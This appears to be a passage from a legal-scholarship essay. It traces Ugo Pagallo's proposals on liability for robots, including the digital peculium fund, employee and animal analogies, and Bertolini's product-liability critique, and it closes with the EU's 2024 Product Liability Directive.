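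However, all these models need adjusting for robots. If owners could escape liability by proving that nobody could have prevented the robot's act, the most unpredictable robots would give their owners the best defence. The animal model's defence of a fortuitous event has a similar problem. The event would have to be something outside the robot, such as a lightning strike. If the robot's own surprising decision counted, the defence would excuse the accidents that worry Pagallo.

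Treating robots like employees becomes difficult when a robot causes harm outside its job. In Asaro's example, the employer pays if a delivery driver hits a parked car on the usual route, but the driver pays if it happens after taking the truck to visit a friend. A robot has no money of its own, so unless the owner also pays for harm done on detours, the victim may get nothing.

Pagallo expects the answer to depend on the type of robot and does not choose between the models. In his conclusion, he speaks of robots as kids, pets and employees. He drops dangerous activities from this list without saying why. Perhaps he thought it wrong to treat every robot as inherently dangerous, a description that would not suit a toy.

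Pagallo worries that strict liability like that of employers would discourage people from using robots, and he offers two ways to soften it. Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars. He also tentatively suggests extending the *peculium* to accidents, so that the owner would owe no more than the value of the robot's fund, "plus, eventually", the insurance. By "eventually" he may well mean "possibly", the meaning of the Italian *eventualmente*.

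### Testing the cap

In an invented example, a robot trades on its own initiative with a fund of €20,000. It breaks a contract, costing a supplier €50,000. Separately, with the fund full again, it knocks down a cyclist and causes €100,000 of harm. The owner has €60,000 of compulsory accident insurance.

| | Broken contract | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Paid from the robot's fund | €20,000 | €20,000 |
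| Paid by compulsory insurance | None | €60,000 |
| Left unpaid | €30,000 | €20,000 |

The supplier loses more money than the cyclist but has a weaker complaint, because before signing it could have checked the fund, asked for a deposit, raised the price or kept the deal below €20,000. Companies with limited liability already do business on these terms. The cyclist could do none of this and never agreed to share the owner's risk, yet the cap moves €20,000 of the cost of the accident from the owner to the cyclist.

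Roman law would sometimes have treated the supplier better. If €35,000 of the contract had paid for urgent repairs to the owner's house, the owner would owe that sum in full under the rules in Gaius. The fund would cover the remaining €15,000, so the supplier would lose nothing.

The cyclist could receive less than the table shows. If the robot broke the contract and hit the cyclist in the same week, and the supplier claimed first, the fund would be empty. The cyclist would receive only the insurance and would be €40,000 short. A single fund for contracts and accidents makes injured people compete with traders for the same money, so lawmakers who wanted to use Pagallo's idea would need to create separate funds or pay the injured first.

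The comparison with cars is also an argument against the cap. Compulsory car insurance usually guarantees the victim a minimum, and the driver owes whatever the policy does not cover. In Pagallo's scheme, the policy and the fund together would set a maximum. He proposed the *peculium* to balance the owner's fear of ruin against the interests of people who do business with the robot, and an injured cyclist is not one of them. Katz was more careful, and thought that even for commercial software, limited liability should probably not extend to the supply of dangerous goods that kill or injure someone.

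### Robots as products

Bertolini considers most of this unnecessary. He argues that the law needs to treat a robot as more than a thing only if it sets its own goals and is conscious of itself. All other robots, however sophisticated, are products, because they either carry out a program or use a freedom that their producer gave them. Product liability rules are therefore the natural ones for them.

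Bertolini denies that learning changes this. In an example he takes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, a lift learns the traffic patterns of a building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this, but Bertolini would still hold the producer liable, because anyone could foresee that the use of a large building changes from time to time. The producer should therefore have fitted a way to override the program. Foreseeability in law concerns kinds of risk. The maker of a driverless car knows that some pedestrian will step into the road, even without knowing when.

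Bertolini also rejects the comparison with animals. He argues that a guide dog that chases a cat is following its instinct against its training, whereas a robot that makes a mistake is still doing what it was built to do, but doing it badly. If robots were legal persons with their own funds, he adds, somebody would still have to provide the money. Legal personhood would mainly cap liability, which insurance or a simple limit on damages could also do.

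This last point is correct, and Pagallo could accept it, since his *peculium* does not require legal personhood. He also has a good answer about contracts, because product liability is of little use to a supplier whose customer's robot fails to pay. The supplier has not been injured by a defective product. Bertolini concedes that it may be useful to register software agents and cap what they can owe, although he would do this by giving them legal personhood.

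Pagallo can point to the limits of the producer's liability for accidents. Under the European directive that Bertolini discusses, a producer is not liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A robot without a defect may also learn dangerous behaviour from the way its owner uses it. Bertolini would hold the owner liable for negligence in clear cases, such as when a user ignores the instructions and lets a robot vacuum cleaner stray into a neighbour's home. Pagallo's liability without fault is meant for cases where neither the producer nor the owner was careless and nobody can show a defect, since the victim may otherwise be left with the loss.

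Pagallo and Bertolini differ less in practice than in theory. For driverless cars, Bertolini suggests that the owner might have to buy insurance and compensate the victim first, and perhaps recover the money from the producer afterwards. He suggests this because it would help a useful technology spread, not because the car is autonomous. He also observes that employers are liable because they profit from their employees' work, even though they do not control every act. He uses this to show that a producer's loss of control over a robot is no excuse, but it also supports Pagallo's use of employers as a model for owners.

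### Asaro's later doubts

By 2016 Asaro, whose toaster comparison Pagallo had used as a starting point, was more worried about the existing rules than Bertolini was. He thought they were inadequate for robots that keep learning after their release, because of the combination of unforeseeable behavior and the robots' lack of legal responsibility for what they do. Unpredictability alone would be manageable if the law could hold whoever introduced it liable. But a learning system may become unpredictable because of its data, without anyone having introduced the unpredictability. A shopping bot in an art project had already bought illegal items online.

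Asaro doubted that the usual remedies would be enough. Some lawyers had proposed treating certain robots like tigers, whose keepers are strictly liable for any harm, and others like domestic animals. Asaro questioned whether an owner could be sure that a robot which keeps changing would stay domesticated. Strict liability could also delay useful machines or bankrupt their makers. Another rule lets victims recover full damages from the richest of several responsible parties, which works well if one of them is a large company. Asaro expected manufacturers to respond by preventing customers from modifying their robots. He also expected that hobbyists who built their own would often be unable to pay.

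He set two conditions for a just system. People who are liable must be able to understand and manage the risk they take on, and victims must receive adequate compensation. Pagallo's cap meets the first condition very well, because the owner knows the largest possible loss in advance. In the invented example, it fails the second because it leaves the victim €20,000 short.

Pagallo could meet both conditions by keeping the cap for contracts and requiring much more insurance for injuries. Asaro would object that insurers need to assess the risk, which is hard if robots are unpredictable. But insurers only need to know roughly how many accidents a large number of similar robots will cause, just as they insure drivers without predicting which ones will crash. This should work for delivery robots or driverless cars, and Bertolini thought that car insurance might even become cheaper, since humans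 cause most crashes. Insurance would be much harder for a robot that is one of a kind or that its owner has rebuilt at home.

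## What the 2013 book kept and changed

In the summer of 2011, Pagallo began to arrange his material by branch of law instead of by image. *Three Roads to Complexity, AI and the Law of Robots* (Pagallo 2011) divides the subject into crimes, contracts and torts, the words that later became the subtitle of his book. He wrote the paper for a workshop in Frankfurt that August, and it appeared in print in 2012. He argues that it is too early to make robots legal persons, but that the law should accept new forms of liability for their behaviour in contracts and torts. The bibliography already lists the studies of surgical robots and automated traders that he relies on in the book.

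In the book, Pagallo gives civilian unmanned vehicles, the subject of "Guns, Ships, and Chauffeurs", their own section and calls self-driving cars "AI chauffeurs".

*The Laws of Robots* (Pagallo 2013) tests the view that robots raise no new legal issues, which is close to Asaro's remark about toasters. For each type of robot, Pagallo asks whether it presents a plain case or a hard one. In a plain case, lawyers agree on how the existing legal terms apply, a criterion he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a hard case, competent lawyers disagree about the terms, the reasoning or the principles. Pagallo can therefore accept that many robots raise no new legal issues while maintaining that others do.

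### Risk takes the place of trust

In *Contracts*, the book's fourth chapter, Pagallo (2013) places robots on a scale of risk. He uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. He puts the da Vinci system, which surgeons use to operate through small incisions, at the safe end. In one study, device failures prevented surgeons from completing only 9 of 350 procedures. The other end of the scale has machines whose behaviour is so hard to predict that nobody has useful figures.

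The 2013 book explains unpredictability more clearly than the articles, which treat it as a single property. An insurer can price accidents that happen at a known rate, even if each one comes as a surprise. New machines have no accident record from which to work out that rate, and the rare accidents that matter most are the hardest to estimate.

Pagallo's evidence for the dangerous end is weaker. By 2005, the Predator drone had 32 times as many accidents per flight hour as manned aircraft, and the Pioneer more than 300 times as many. These rates are alarming, but the risk they describe is measurable. He also describes a Predator that crashed in Arizona in 2006 after gliding within 100 feet of two homes. Its operator had switched control stations and accidentally cut off the fuel. Investigators blamed poor oversight, pilot error and inadequate maintenance, so the crash is weak evidence about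 machines that make surprising decisions.

By the end of the chapter, he puts these drones in the same legal class as the da Vinci system, as tools that existing law can handle. Even a very dangerous robot can therefore present a plain case. In his view, a case is hard because the robot acts as an agent.

Trust was a main subject of "Robotrust", but Pagallo does not discuss it in the contracts chapter, where it would naturally belong. He writes instead about risk, predictability and the delegation of tasks. Little is lost, since he had already set aside the difference between trusting a robot and a robot's trust in other machines.

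### A plain case in surgery

Roland Mracek had prostate surgery with a da Vinci robot at Bryn Mawr Hospital in June 2005. He said the robot repeatedly displayed error messages, shut down and would not restart, and he blamed it for his erectile dysfunction and groin pain. He sued the hospital and the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, for product liability, negligence and breach of warranty. The court dismissed the hospital from the case. Mracek offered no expert report because he thought an ordinary juror could see the defect. In 2009 the court ruled for the manufacturer without a trial. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2010 because nothing in the record showed that the alleged malfunction had caused his injuries.

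Pagallo calls this a plain case. He argues that the court would have applied the same ideas of defect, cause and negligence even if Mracek had proved the link. An operating theatre is a controlled setting that limits what the robot can do.

This is convincing on legal concepts. But a case that is simple for lawyers may still be very difficult for a patient, who has to pay an expert to explain a complex machine. The cyclist hit by a shopping robot would have the same problem. *Mracek* is therefore also evidence for Pagallo's view that the burden of proof can decide a case, though he does not use it that way.

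### Why a trading robot is more than a tool

The chapter's main hard case is the robot that trades. Pagallo admits that most of the research concerns software, but thinks that the software raises some of the same issues as physical robots. The simplest programs, called zero-intelligence agents, make random bids and offers, excluding any that would lose money. They have outperformed untrained humans in experimental auctions, and markets made up only of them tend towards the same average prices and quantities as human markets. However, programmed traders have done badly against skilled human speculators. Zero-intelligence agents can also produce bubbles and crashes when too much happens at once.

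Pagallo explains the success of zero-intelligence agents with the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that intelligence can emerge from the rules of a market rather than from the choices of its members. He uses this idea to argue that robots have intentions that matter in civil law. But if the rules of the auction produce the good prices, those prices are not evidence that a random bidder intends anything. A zero-intelligence agent also does not respond to its surroundings, so it fails the interaction test that Pagallo set for agents in "Killers".

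His argument about delegation is better. He quotes Sartor, who points out that someone who uses such a program lets it decide whether to make a contract and on what terms. People do the same when they appoint a human agent, but not when they send an order by post.

The law of the time mostly treated these programs as tools. Under a model American statute of 1999, for example, anyone who used an electronic agent was bound by what it did, even if no human had reviewed it. Pagallo objects that this assigns too many losses to the same person. He follows the legal theorists Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who distinguish three kinds of error. The shopping robot can illustrate them:

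- In a specification error, someone gives the robot the wrong instructions, such as an order for 400 bags of coffee instead of four.
- In an induction error, the robot draws the wrong conclusion from its owner's preferences and buys a coffee the owner would have refused.
- In a malfunction, a fault makes the robot offer €9,000 for one bag.

Chopra and White want the loss to fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. The grocer can see that €9,000 is a mistake, but may have no reason to question an order for 400 bags. Pagallo summarizes their results as follows:

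| Who should bear the loss? | Specification error | Induction error | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the robot | Yes | Yes | Sometimes no |
| User of the robot | Yes | No | Sometimes no |
| Third party | No | No | Sometimes yes |

The table combines two situations, so it is easy to misread. A shop that runs its own sales program bears the loss from both specification and induction errors. On eBay, where customers use the company's bidding program, a customer who enters the wrong limit should bear the resulting loss, while eBay should bear losses from the program's bad inferences. The two "yes" entries under specification do not mean that both parties should pay for the same mistake.

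Some of these results do not require robots to be agents. Courts can already cancel a contract if one side knew that the other had made a serious mistake, and Pagallo appeals to the existing conventions of business and civil law. The division between operators and users is a stronger reason to abandon the tool approach, because a rule that binds whoever uses the program does not separate the operator's mistakes from the user's.

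### The digital peculium

The fund that Pagallo proposed in "Killers" returns as the "digital peculium" of a trading robot. His example is i-Jeeves, a robotic assistant that arranges a professor's lecture tour and books the flights and hotels itself. The professor could lose only the money in the robot's portfolio, plus perhaps some compulsory insurance, and the hotels would know that money backed the booking.

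Pagallo repeats his account of the Roman cap from "Killers", again without saying that it did not cover slaves who ran ships or shops.

His new Roman evidence has the same weakness. According to the *Digest*, Justinian's collection of legal writings, a master who did not want people to make contracts with his shop manager could put up a notice saying so. It had to be written in plain letters, in a language local people could read, and posted conspicuously in front of the shop. If rain or age destroyed it, the master was liable again. Pagallo uses this to show that people who dealt with slaves could find out the limits of a slave's authority. But the rule concerned managers for whose contracts the master was otherwise fully liable, so it is better evidence for disclosure than for a cap on liability. A modern version would let owners limit their liability only if customers could easily see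 the limit, which would fit well with Katz's register.

The book also goes further than "Killers", where the owner could lose the fund but remained the debtor. Pagallo now suggests that in some cases "only robots" should be liable, with the fund as security. Designers, manufacturers, operators and users would not be liable. People dealing with the robot would no longer need to ask whether it had exceeded its powers, or who had given it those powers.

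Pagallo originally aimed to shield owners from liability, but the new rule would also shield producers and designers. A creditor who found the fund empty would have nobody left to sue, and a manufacturer whose bad code caused the loss would have less reason to correct it.

### Cars and household robots

Pagallo recommends this kind of accountability particularly for self-driving cars, which were still experimental when he wrote. By 2010, Google's cars had driven 230,000 kilometres with some human intervention but only 1,600 without any. Nevada passed the first law authorizing autonomous vehicles on public roads in 2011.

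His best example is car sharing. A shared car has many users, and a passenger who rides in it for ten minutes has no control over how it was built or maintained. If the fund belongs to the car, an injured person does not have to find out which person to sue.

Pagallo expects programs like Google's to supply enough data to set the size of the fund and the insurance premiums. But once that data exists, the car would move to the measurable end of his own scale, and ordinary compulsory insurance would work without releasing the manufacturer from liability.

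Pagallo is more cautious about robots in the home. A robot like Rosey, the maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, might look after an elderly woman and injure one of her visitors. The visitor has no contract with anyone, and he says that such cases go beyond the *peculium*. In "Killers" he had tentatively extended this fund to accidents in general. The book keeps it for some, such as road accidents, and leaves the others to tort law.

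Pagallo keeps the comparisons with children, animals and employees but connects them more closely to kinds of liability. He mentions strict liability, as for dangerous animals, liability for careless control of a robot, and an employer's liability for what artificial employees do. He adds that which side bears the burden of proof may depend on which comparison applies. Connecting the comparisons to liability is more useful than the list in "Killers", because a robot toy and a robot butler need not come under the same rule.

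### Agents without personhood

In the book, Pagallo calls robots that can make contracts for people "strict agents", meaning that they have legal agency. The term is unrelated to strict liability.

Pagallo acknowledges that legal systems differ on whether a robot can be an agent without being a legal person. American law allows this in principle, but in France and Italy an agent must have legal personality. Italian legislators would therefore have to change the law before a robot could be an agent without it.

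In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Pagallo described how his position had developed. By his account, the Tarragona paper extended Reynolds and Ishikawa's work on robot crime to contracts and torts, "Picciotto Roboto" returned to criminal law, and the book summed up the analysis. His account makes the development look tidier than it was because it omits "Killers", which covers all three fields and which he submitted before the Tarragona conference.

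He also restates the book's scheme as three positions a robot could hold: a legal person with constitutional rights, an accountable agent in contracts and business, or simply a source of responsibility for humans. He thought that the European Parliament had confused the first two in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause.

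Pagallo argues that the law has different reasons for granting agency and personhood. Lawmakers might make robots agents because this helps business run efficiently. They recognize humans as persons because of their dignity, consciousness and capacity to suffer, which robots lack. He gives examples of each status without the other. The European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality, while New Zealand has made a river a legal person although it does no business. On this basis, he thinks it may make sense for the Finnish company Tieto to have given an AI system a vote in a management team. He scorns Saudi Arabia's 2017 decision to make the robot Sophia a citizen, comparing it to Caligula's plan to make his horse a senator.

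The distinction is less clear when only the robot is liable. If a robot alone owes a debt and pays it from its own fund, it has a duty of its own, which is at least a limited form of legal personhood. The Roman *peculium* avoided this problem because it still belonged to the master. Pagallo can deny that his robots are persons mainly because he reserves the word for a status that includes constitutional rights. His disagreement with the Parliament is therefore partly about terminology, since its proposal also concerned who pays for damage.

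Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected on more practical grounds that people could use robots to protect themselves from liability, and that a robot with an empty account could not compensate anyone. Pagallo treats this as an empirical question about how to keep robots accountable, and recommends experiments in special zones like the one Japan set up in Tsukuba in 2011. Such zones could show how often robots cause harm and how large a fund they need. But whatever the experiments show, a limited fund can run out, and lawmakers would still have to decide who bears the rest of the loss.

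In the same paper, he describes a digital *peculium* for self-driving cars as a counterpart to the public funds that compensate victims of road accidents. This is a better use of the idea because such funds exist to help victims whom ordinary insurance does not compensate, whereas the *peculium* in "Killers" also limited what the victim could recover.

European lawmakers have since taken a different route. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. It also allows courts to presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which would help patients like Mracek. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Commission withdrew its separate proposal for an AI Liability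 Directive in 2025. The new directive keeps liability with manufacturers and other businesses, and creates neither electronic persons nor funds for robots. It does not cover debts from a robot's bad contracts, which Pagallo designed the digital *peculium* to address.
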